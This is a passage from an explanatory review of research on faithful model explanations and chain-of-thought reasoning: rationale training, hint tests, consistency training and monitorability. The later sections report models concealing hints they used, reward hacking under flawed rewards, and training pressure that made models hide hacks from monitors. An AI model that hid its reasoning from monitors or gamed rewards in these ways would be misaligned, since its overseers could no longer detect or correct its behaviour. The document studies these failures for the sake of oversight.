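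Developers can also use an attribution that covers the whole network, which makes it harder to reduce the explanation loss by moving the shortcut to another layer. But training on the usual weighted sum of losses may then barely change the attribution (third row of the table). Ferreira and colleagues chose λ and other settings by classification performance, which favoured models on which the explanation loss had little effect.

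Better accuracy on new sources is useful whether or not the model's reasons have changed, but it isn't evidence that they have. Among Ferreira and colleagues' models, those that agreed more with the human marks were no more accurate on new sources, and those that relied most on marked words did worse there. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one type of network on one task, sentiment, where clues are often spread across a whole review. A model that has to decide from a few marked words may lose context it needs.

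## Does teaching a model to explain its answers make the explanations true?

A highlight can contain only words from the text, so it can't include the step that connects those words to the answer. Suppose one sentence describes an adult holding a stick and another describes the adult as empty-handed. The right words to highlight are "stick" and "empty-handed", but neither sentence includes the reason they conflict, which is that holding something occupies a hand. Researchers have therefore trained models on explanations that people wrote in ordinary language, each giving the reason for a single answer.

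### From human explanations to WT5

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset that much of this work uses. It builds on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The adult with the stick comes from an e-SNLI item labeled "contradiction", with the written explanation "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

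More than 6,000 crowd workers wrote the explanations, with an error rate of just under 10% in a sample of 1,000.

SNLI contains strong shortcuts. Hypotheses with "nobody" or "sleeping" are mostly contradictions, and a network that receives only the hypothesis can label 67% of the test pairs correctly. Camburu and colleagues trained a similar network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone. It wrote correct explanations for about 7 out of 100 pairs, while a network trained on labels labelled 66 of the same 100 correctly. They conclude that shortcuts help much less with explaining than with labelling. But a model that receives both sentences can take its label from a shortcut and still use the premise to write a good explanation.

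*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) uses a very simple method to train T5, a Google language model that treats every task as turning one text into another. When the word "explain" precedes a film review, the model learns to write a label and an explanation, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without that word, it writes only the label. The training uses the ordinary language-model loss.

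The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, labelled 92.3% of e-SNLI examples correctly. Raters judged that 90% of its explanations supported the label, compared with 78% of the human explanations in the dataset. On CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, the figures were 30% for the model and 16% for the human explanations. Many of the human explanations in CoS-E are nonsense, such as "health complications" for a question about what one fills with ink to print.

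On CoS-E, training with only 100 explanations worked about as well as training with thousands. T5 could probably already write a reasonable justification, and the examples mostly taught it when to do so. Narang and colleagues themselves warn that the model could be making up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

### The loss rewards resemblance

This loss rewards plausible explanations, and it can even push a model away from faithful ones. Suppose an annotator explains why "It becomes gimmicky instead of compelling" is labeled negative by writing "gimmicky is a criticism". Classifier A, which relies on "becomes", gets a lower loss by learning to write that sentence than by giving its actual reason, that the review contains "becomes".

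Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, point out a related problem with scoring explanations by their similarity to human ones. The human explanation always supports the correct label, so when a model gives the wrong label, its explanation scores better if it supports the correct label instead of the model's answer.

Prompts can have the same effect as the loss. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models explained their answers by editing the text in a way that should change the answer. When told to identify evidence-like words first, the models made edits that looked more human but reflected their own decisions less well.

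### What the order guarantees

Developers can arrange the label and the explanation in three main ways, and each supports a different conclusion about faithfulness.

In an **explain-then-predict** model, one network writes an explanation and a second network chooses the label from the explanation alone. As in a select-then-predict model, the second network can't use anything the explanation leaves out. However, the first network can choose a label for any reason and then write an explanation that reveals it. Human explanations in e-SNLI nearly always reveal the label. A network given only these explanations chose the correct label 96.83% of the time.

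A **predict-then-explain** model produces its label before its explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the label. The explanation is faithful only if the part of the model that generates it happens to use the same information as the classifier.

WT5 also writes the label before the explanation, so the explanation doesn't influence the label. But the same parameters produce both, which makes them more likely to share information, though training doesn't require them to.

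In Camburu and colleagues' experiments, adding an explanation after the label barely changed accuracy (83.96%, compared with 84.01% without explanations). Writing the explanation first lowered accuracy to 81.59%. It also raised the share of correct explanations from 35% to 50%, and to 64% when the network writing them could also use attention. The comparison of these shares is rough because the researchers checked about 100 items per model by hand and had selected the label-first model for its accuracy alone.

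Explaining first works less well when the explanation only makes sense alongside the question. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The human explanation is that this usually indicates a good time. A network that receives only this sentence and the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" has to guess what the question was. On the five-option version of CoS-E, a network chose correctly 68.6% of the time from human explanations alone, and 80.8% when it also received the question. But a network that receives the question can ignore the explanation, so its answer is no longer guaranteed to depend on the explanation.

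### Explanations that give the answer away

"The answer is contradiction" lets a reader predict the model's output perfectly, but it explains nothing. Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to reduce the credit for such explanations. An observer tries to predict the model's output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. The observer is another T5 network that stands in for a person. If it succeeds from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The score is

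LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

where LAS₁ covers the leaking explanations and LAS₀ the others. Each is the observer's accuracy with the input and explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone.

Here is an invented case with 100 answers:

| Explanations | Number | Correct from input alone | Correct with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | +0.25 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −0.10 |

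The observer's overall accuracy rises from 72% to 90%, but LAS is only (0.25 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.075, or 7.5 points, because the explanations that don't leak the answer lower the observer's accuracy by 10 points. LAS corrects for leakage only partly, since it still counts the 25-point gain from leaking explanations, which they could achieve just by restating the answer.

Human explanations leaked about 97% of the time on e-SNLI and 85% on CoS-E. These are the LAS scores, in points:

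| Source of explanations | e-SNLI | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| One model, explanation written without the label | −15.8 | −7.1 |
| One model, explanation written for its predicted label | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Separate models, explanation written first | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Separate models, one explanation for every possible answer | 6.7 | 10.3 |

The best method generates an argument for each possible answer, and a classifier then chooses between them. The method's scores are close to those for human explanations, but the margins of error are three to five points.

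Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations depended most on whether an explanation gave the answer away, and hardly at all on LAS. High approval, like that for WT5, may therefore partly reflect leakage. Hase and colleagues tried to reduce leakage by rewarding explanations that helped the observer when it also had the input and penalising those that gave the answer away by themselves. For one model, leakage on CoS-E fell from 86% to 75%. Only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

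A high LAS wouldn't establish faithfulness either. The explanation "Gimmicky is a criticism" helps an observer predict that A will label this review negative. But the observer would then also expect A to label "The second half becomes magnificent" positive, and would probably be wrong.

### Do the label and explanation share information?

Wiegreffe and colleagues found some evidence that labels and explanations are connected inside a jointly trained T5. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the word embeddings. On the three-option version of CoS-E, the labels and explanations both withstood noise up to a variance of 15 and broke down at around 20. If one had withstood much more noise than the other, they could not have been closely linked.

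In a second test, the researchers used gradients to find the input words that mattered most for the label. They hid the top 10%, 20% or 30% of these words and retrained the model. This made the explanations less useful for finding the correct answer than hiding the same number of random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation also lowered label accuracy more than hiding random words did. Both tests gave similar results on e-SNLI and the two versions of CoS-E.

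This is evidence that such a model's explanations are connected to its labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these properties as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The strongest noise turned the whole output into gibberish, which could happen to almost any two outputs of one model. Words that help determine the right label also tend to matter for a sensible explanation, so two separately trained networks might also pass the second test.

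### Explanations on unfamiliar data

Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, tested whether models that learn to explain their answers on one dataset can do so on others. They trained about 700 versions of two open language models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to give a label and an explanation. The training data came from e-SNLI or from e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3. They evaluated the models on 19 other datasets covering inference between sentences, fact-checking, and detecting false statements in summaries.

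An OLMo model trained on 128 e-FEVER examples per label predicted labels best, with an average macro F1 of 63.2. A T5 model trained on all of e-SNLI scored 56.3 but wrote the best explanations according to an automatic acceptability score, which correlated moderately (0.48) with human ratings. Its average acceptability score fell from 44.4 out of 100 on inference to 28.9 on fact-checking and 19.6 on summaries, where the texts are much longer. More training examples didn't always help. The OLMo model trained on all of e-SNLI got the lowest human rating of 13 models, 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the others scored between 0.59 and 0.68.

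Yang and colleagues also report that models with more accurate labels tend to write better explanations. This is partly because the acceptability score judges every explanation against the correct label, even when the model predicted another one, so an accurate explanation of a wrong prediction would score badly. The human raters judged only explanations of correct predictions. The study shows that the ability to write plausible explanations can carry over to new data, but it doesn't test whether those explanations are faithful.

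### When explanations help accuracy

Writing an explanation before the answer can also change the answer. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on 18 tasks. For each task, they compared training on answers alone with training on explanations followed by answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer.

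Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. It rose on science questions and by more than 40 points on all four sets of mathematics problems. The losses were mostly on tasks such as classifying sentiment or topics, where the model did well without explanations. The losses disappeared when the researchers replaced the explanations with blank tokens of the same length, so the content of the explanations had caused them.

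They also examined 100 cases in which the explaining model was wrong and the answer-only model was right. The explanation was illogical in 57%, missed the point in 18%, and only repeated the problem in 23%. For a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference, the model wrote about business decisions and chose "business", but the correct label was "science/technology". The answer contradicted the explanation in only 2% of cases. This is consistent with the explanations influencing the answers, though a model could also choose an answer first and write an explanation to match it.

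Reliability improved more often than accuracy. Zhu and colleagues measured reliability by expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and gets 60% right, the gap is 0.30. To estimate confidence, they sampled ten outputs per question and calculated the share that gave the most common answer.

Training with explanations gave a lower calibration error than training on answers alone in 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks that improved most, the average error was 0.059 with explanations and 0.506 without them. Across all tasks, gains in accuracy and gains in calibration had a correlation of 0.97. This is partly because a model that is nearly always certain has a calibration error close to its error rate, so anything that makes it more accurate also makes it better calibrated.

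### Checking explanations against the model

Training can also compare an explanation with the model's own behaviour instead of with a person's wording. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this approach introspective interpretability. Its main practical appeal is that users can ask the model a follow-up question in an ordinary chat, without special tools.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models known preferences and tested whether the models could report them. They trained GPT-4o on choices made by 100 fictional agents, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each agent had random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the training data never stated these weights. The trained model's reports of how much weight it gave each attribute correlated 0.54 with the weights estimated from its choices. The original GPT-4o's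 reports correlated only 0.10 with those estimates, so common sense doesn't explain the result. The researchers then trained the model on correct reports for half of the agents, and the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. This training also improved its reports about preferences that nobody had deliberately given it.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used interventions to produce the correct explanations. In one experiment, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether removing it changed the answer of Qwen3-8B, an open model. In another, they replaced part of the model's internal state for "Paris is the capital of" with the matching part for "Rome is the capital of", and recorded the new output. They then trained models to predict the results of such changes. The table shows how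 often a model correctly predicted both whether the output changed and what it became:

| Model making the prediction about Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing an internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with this training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with this training | 83.4% | 64.0% |

Qwen's lead over Llama suggests a model can use its own internals to describe itself. It may do this by working out what it would answer without the hint, which would accurately describe the hint's effect but not the steps between the hint and the answer. The training also changed the copy of Qwen that made the predictions, but not the model it described.

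Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, applied a similar check to free-form explanations on e-SNLI and other tasks. In their example, Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When "secretly" is inserted before "stayed", the model answers that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" if inserting it changed the answer, and not otherwise. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward for its output, and gave a reward of 1 when the explanation followed this rule and 0 when it didn't.

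Before training, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it was close to zero. After training, it was 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 in Qwen3-8B for inserted words, and 0.66 and 0.61 for hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Half of the test insertions changed the answer, so if explanations wrongly mentioned and wrongly omitted insertions equally often, a correlation of 0.66 means they were correct in about 83% of cases.

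Ordinary supervised training was less successful. It taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, but their free explanations still didn't mention the insertions that had changed it. The effects of reinforcement learning carried over to new datasets but hardly to new kinds of influence. Llama trained on inserted words scored only 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

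Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered before training began, but training may change which ones matter. Some of the improvement could come from the model's answers shifting to match the old records, and the team did not measure that shift or any change in accuracy. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. In its experiments, models were trained on fixed descriptions of their behaviour, but as that behaviour changed, the models' own descriptions changed with it and were more accurate than the ones used in training.

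An explanation can be true even if the reason it gives is a bad one, such as that the model followed a teacher's hint. Li and colleagues suggest that training could instead keep a sensible explanation and change the model's behaviour to match it, but they didn't test this.

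## Can a model be trained so that its written reasoning decides the answer?

An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. With written reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model works through the problem in text before it answers. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 30% of a made-up people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and chose "7.2%" from five options. A reader can check each step, and the last one seems to produce the answer.

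Writing the reasoning before the answer allows the reasoning to decide the answer but doesn't ensure it, because the model still has access to the question and may answer from that alone. The task loss is just as low when it does.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes ignored reasoning, which has little effect on the answer, from biased reasoning, which leads to the answer only because of an influence it never mentions. Researchers test for these failures in different ways.

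### Planting a hint

Researchers detect biased reasoning by adding a hint and checking whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the reasoning should mention the hint. Cheah and colleagues checked explanations in much the same way. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. One of their hints was a set of worked examples in which the right option was always "(A)". Models then wrote reasoning in favour of "(A)" on a new question without mentioning the pattern.

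Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tested nine kinds of hint on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Without a hint, the model reasoned in one case that an oil spill would reduce the nutrients available to plants. With a hint towards the opposite option, it wrote that oil can break down and increase them. The researchers checked 1,040 responses that followed a hint and found that, for most kinds of hint, the reasoning never mentioned the hint. When a user had suggested an answer, GPT-3.5 mentioned the suggestion 4% of the time. On exam questions, 27.2% of its responses contained biased reasoning that was internally consistent and supported the answer, so readers could not have detected the bias from the text alone.

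The problem found in GPT-3.5 persists in newer models trained to reason at length. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which such models used a hint in the question to answer it but wrote that the question contained no hint. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The test reveals one omission, which doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false.

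### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues test whether a model ignores its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. They either cut it off after each sentence and ask for an answer immediately, or insert a mistake and let the model continue from there. In the Huhulian example, they changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

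They ran both tests on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters. The last two columns give roughly the average share of answers that changed, taken over all the places where a cut or a mistake could occur:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
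| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers depended on its reasoning in algebra but hardly at all in easy science. The accuracy gained from reasoning poorly predicted this dependence. On the logic questions, reasoning improved accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra.

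Lanham and colleagues also looked for the kind of private code that select-then-predict models develop. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so the model was probably not storing information in its choice of words. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no benefit over answering directly, so the model wasn't using the extra length to do calculations it didn't write down either.

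Larger models relied on their written reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than that of the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, models relied on reasoning less as they got larger and as the sums got easier, since a model that can already do a sum in one step doesn't need to write out the steps.

Keeping the same answer after the reasoning is altered can also be a good sign, because the model may have corrected the error. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) found in *Making Reasoning Matter* that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning. In mathematics, it often treated the altered steps as wrong and continued with correct ones, so a low rate of changed answers there partly reflects skill at correcting errors.

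### Letting a program compute the answer

The most secure way to tie an answer to its reasoning is to have a separate program, not the language model, work out the answer from what the model wrote. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) does this with a few examples in the prompt and no extra training. When asked how many cars are in a car park that held three before two more arrived, the model breaks the problem into subquestions and writes a short Python program for them. A Python interpreter then runs the program and returns 5. For the question "Would a pear sink in water?", the model writes down the densities of pears and water, and a logic program compares them.

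The interpreter receives only the program, so nothing else can affect the answer. The design resembles a select-then-predict model, but its second half follows fixed rules and never learns, so it can't pick up a private code. Lyu and colleagues also found that it improved accuracy. With Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, it did better than ordinary written reasoning on nine of ten benchmarks. The relative gains were 6.3% on mathematics problems, 3.4% on planning, 5.5% on questions that need several facts and 21.4% on working out family relationships. (A relative gain of 6.3% would take an accuracy of 60% to about 64%.)

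The guarantee covers only what happens after the model writes the program. Lyu and colleagues don't claim that anyone can inspect how the model wrote it. If a user hints that pears sink, the model could write too high a density, and the interpreter would correctly calculate from that number that the pear sinks. *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a similar design for logic problems, claims faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. *SymbolLKG* (2026) sends the solver's error messages back to the model until the code runs. This fixes code that crashes but can miss code that runs but solves the wrong problem.

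*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that small translation errors can have large effects, that translation can lose information the solver needs, and that the solver's search can grow exponentially with the problem's difficulty. Many questions also have no useful translation, and *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that the approach doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning. For example, a program could store the claim that "gimmicky" is a criticism, but the language model would still have to make that judgement.

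### Answering subquestions separately

Radhakrishnan and colleagues keep the reasoning in ordinary language but limit the text the model receives at each step. In one of their questions, the model must decide whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. It might write subquestions about how many members each band had. It answers each subquestion in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestions, then receives the collected answers and decides. A hint in the original question can't affect a subanswer unless the model copies it into the subquestion.

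They compared this with ordinary written reasoning and with subquestions that the model asks and answers in one continuous text. All three methods used the same prompted model, a relative of Anthropic's Claude 1.3, on four sets of questions:

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity to cutting | Sensitivity to mistakes | Change in accuracy with misleading hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 points |
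| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 points |

Answering subquestions separately made the final answer depend more on the reasoning and less on the hints. The fresh contexts seem to protect against hints, because answering subquestions in a single text did worse than ordinary reasoning on that measure. Separate subquestions were less accurate than ordinary reasoning, though, and kept only about a third of its gain over the 79.7% the model scored with examples but no written reasoning. The final step also includes the original question, so the model can still disregard the subanswers.

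### Rewarding answers that follow the reasoning

Paul and colleagues directly train for answers that depend on the written reasoning. In their method, FRODO, one small language model writes the reasoning, and another answers from the question and that reasoning. GPT-3 generated the training texts, which include a correct chain of reasoning for each question and altered chains that lead to a different answer. Training makes the first model more likely to write the correct chain than the altered ones.

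The answering model learns from three losses. Take the question "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" The correct reasoning is that Poseidon is a Greek god of the sea and Vulcan a Roman god of fire, so the answer is "no". Suppose an altered version claims that both ruled the sea, which would make the answer "yes". The losses are:

1. −log P("no") given the correct reasoning. This is the task loss.
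2. −log P("yes") given the altered reasoning.
3. max(0, 1 − d), where d is how much higher the model scores "no" with the correct reasoning than with the altered one.

(The paper prints the sign of d the other way round in the third loss, which would reward the opposite of what its text describes.)

A model that ignores the reasoning and always gives "no" a probability of 0.95 has losses of 0.05, 3.00 and 1.00. A model that gives a probability of 0.90 to whichever answer the reasoning it receives supports has losses of 0.11, 0.11 and 0. With equal weights, the losses total 4.05 for the first model and 0.21 for the second. The task loss alone would slightly favour the first model.

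This table compares FRODO with ordinary training on the same kind of reasoning:

| Model | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | Comparisons (QuaRel) | Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | Combining two facts (QASC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 65.1% → 82.1% | 84.2% → 93.5% | 73.3% → 80.1% | 72.0% → 75.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 78.2% → 81.9% | 70.8% → 78.2% | 83.5% → 84.9% | 70.1% → 72.3% |

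The 17-point gain on StrategyQA is probably overstated, because the baseline looks unusually weak. An ordinarily trained T5 of the same size scored 65.1% on StrategyQA after training on it, but 67.6% after training on OpenBookQA instead.

FRODO increased dependence on the reasoning less than it increased accuracy. When Paul and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an altered version, accuracy on StrategyQA fell by 39.9 points with FRODO and 32.2 points with ordinary training. On QuaRel, it fell by 31.2 and 29.2 points. Training rewarded almost exactly this behaviour, so the small gain on QuaRel is disappointing. FRODO also doesn't prevent biased reasoning, because the model that writes the reasoning can first choose an answer for a bad reason, as in an explain-then-predict model. And a model that follows altered reasoning to any conclusion is less able to catch its own mistakes.

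More recent methods pursue the same aim without such altered chains. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trains models so that information relevant to the answer passes through the reasoning instead of going directly from the question to the answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's own output, so it needs neither correct labels nor a second model to judge the text. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to hide things from a monitor. The reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. However, a chain that states the answer in its first line, or encodes it, would also score well on mutual information.

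### Training away the influence of a hint

Chua and colleagues take another route and train the model to reason as if the hint weren't there. The procedure, called bias-augmented consistency training, has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and keep its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a hint towards a randomly chosen option.
3. Train the model to produce the original reasoning and answer from the hinted question.

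It matters that the hinted answer is chosen at random, because if the hints always pointed to wrong answers, the model could learn to avoid the hinted option and would still be influenced by the hint. Nobody has to know the correct answer, because the training target is the model's own response without the hint. Li and colleagues suggested changing a model's behaviour to match a sensible explanation, and this method does something close to that.

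The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such pairs, all with one kind of hint, a user's suggestion, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. They then measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when a hint pointed to it. The control model had the same amount of extra training without hints. All figures are percentage points:

| Hint | Before | Control | Consistency training |
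|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Earlier example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight kinds not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training the model to resist one hint also made it more resistant to most of the others, though judging by the control, about a third of the average improvement came from the extra training itself. Biased reasoning that is internally consistent, which readers can't detect, fell from 27.2% to 15.1% of responses on the exam questions.

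The training slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control model scored 61.1%. On tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy dropped from 52.4% to 45.0%, so the model had learned to disregard some text it should have followed. The training did not make its answers more consistent when the researchers reworded a question.

This training makes reasoning more faithful by removing an influence, but it doesn't teach the model to report the influences that remain. Developers also need a version of the prompt without the influence, which is hard to create when the influence is the order of the options, because every list has an order.

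### Training a model to mention the hint

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested what happens when later training rewards the model for following hints. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend. Following an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, the researchers used reinforcement learning with a flawed reward. In 90% of the questions, a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" pointed to a wrong answer, and only that answer earned a reward.

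Before this stage, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B what they call verbalization fine-tuning. They looked for questions where a hint had changed Llama's answer but its reasoning didn't mention the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 then edited the reasoning Llama had written when it wasn't given the hint, changing as little as possible, so that it acknowledged the hint and ended at the hinted answer. The researchers trained Llama on these edited texts, along with cases in which the hint had no effect and the reasoning didn't mention it.

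Their main measure is the share of all responses that follow a hint without saying so:

undetected rate = (1 − share of influenced answers that mention the hint) × share of answers influenced by the hint

The fine-tuning used two kinds of hint, and the results cover five others:

| Training before the flawed reward | Mentions the hint, before RL | Mentions the hint, after RL | Undetected rate after RL |
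|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

After reinforcement learning with the flawed reward, all three models followed the hints more than 99% of the time. Consistency training had worked best before that, with an undetected rate of 2.5% against 6% for verbalization fine-tuning, but training on the flawed reward undid the improvement. The better method therefore depends on what the developers expect later training to reward. They at least have a chance to notice a flawed reward if the model still mentions its shortcuts.

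The rise from 43% to 94% is surprising, since the reward didn't depend on what the model mentioned. Turpin and colleagues suggest that writing about the hint makes the hack easier to learn. On questions without hints, accuracy fell from 73% to 70% after the fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning it was 63%, compared with 65% for the model that hadn't been fine-tuned first.

A planted hint is one sentence, so it is about the easiest influence to put into words. *llms struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* notes that researchers still know little about how much of a longer internal computation models can describe. Turpin and colleagues' results come from one small model and multiple-choice questions, and they don't show whether a model would mention a subtler influence that nobody can write as a sentence.

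### What reinforcement learning does to reasoning

Reinforcement learning on correct answers is a standard way to train reasoning models. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, it can strengthen shortcuts, as the task loss can, even if the reasoning text never mentions them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which this training made a model rely more on hints without a proportional increase in how often its reasoning disclosed that reliance. The untreated Llama in Turpin and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case because it was rewarded for following hints. It went from following about 10% of them to nearly all, while disclosure rose by three points.

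Faithfulness can also fall when the reward is sound. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Training them for accuracy often made their reasoning less faithful, even without misleading captions. The researchers then gave a reward only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it. This kept answers and reasoning consistent, but the models could still learn shortcuts instead of learning to tell valid reasoning from invalid.

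Scoring the reasoning for quality may be worse than not scoring it at all. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares models trained only on outcomes with models rewarded by a second model that judged the entire response, including the reasoning. The outcome-trained models were better at mentioning hints. Models that judge whole responses tend to give higher scores to fluent and confident text, so they reward reasoning for sounding plausible. According to the survey, however, mentioning hints is a narrow measure of faithfulness.

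Training on human feedback has had mixed effects on how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. In Paul and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, altering the reasoning lowered accuracy by 27.5 points for the basic 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 but by only 1.4 points for its chat version, which was trained on human feedback. ChatGPT, also trained that way, lost 57.8 points. These gaps may partly reflect differences in skill, because a model that rarely solves a problem has little accuracy to lose.

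### What laboratories reported in 2026

Penalising what the reasoning reveals can make it less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures on this from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning text, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the reward didn't have access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the change. The first run was not part of any production model, so the figures don't measure how much Gemini 4's own reasoning changed.

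A model's written reasoning can become less informative even if the developer never scores it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and how far it can change its written reasoning on demand, which is called controllability. OpenAI found that better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes improve performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase controllability. Neither sign measures monitorability directly, but OpenAI concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The company has relied on such monitoring in its models' safety cases.

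That shift may already have begun. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its internal state through the same layers several times. Looping gives a model more steps of computation before writing a word.

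Controllability can also go unnoticed. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a controllability benchmark than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

### Does reasoning have to be faithful to be useful?

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should read a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave, even though they will miss some misbehaviour. The reasoning doesn't have to be a full explanation to be useful for this. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its steps, some of those steps have to appear in the text. A monitor can catch a harmful plan from them even if the text leaves out other influences. Lanham and colleagues' algebra results fit this argument, because the model got only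 28% right without reasoning and changed most of its answers after reasoning.

Even incomplete disclosure can be useful. If a model follows a hint in 1,000 answers and mentions it in 11% of them, developers have about 110 examples of the problem and can search for the rest. Disclosure of three kinds of hint fell to zero after consistency training, and Turpin and colleagues similarly point out that without examples, developers may not know there is anything to look for.

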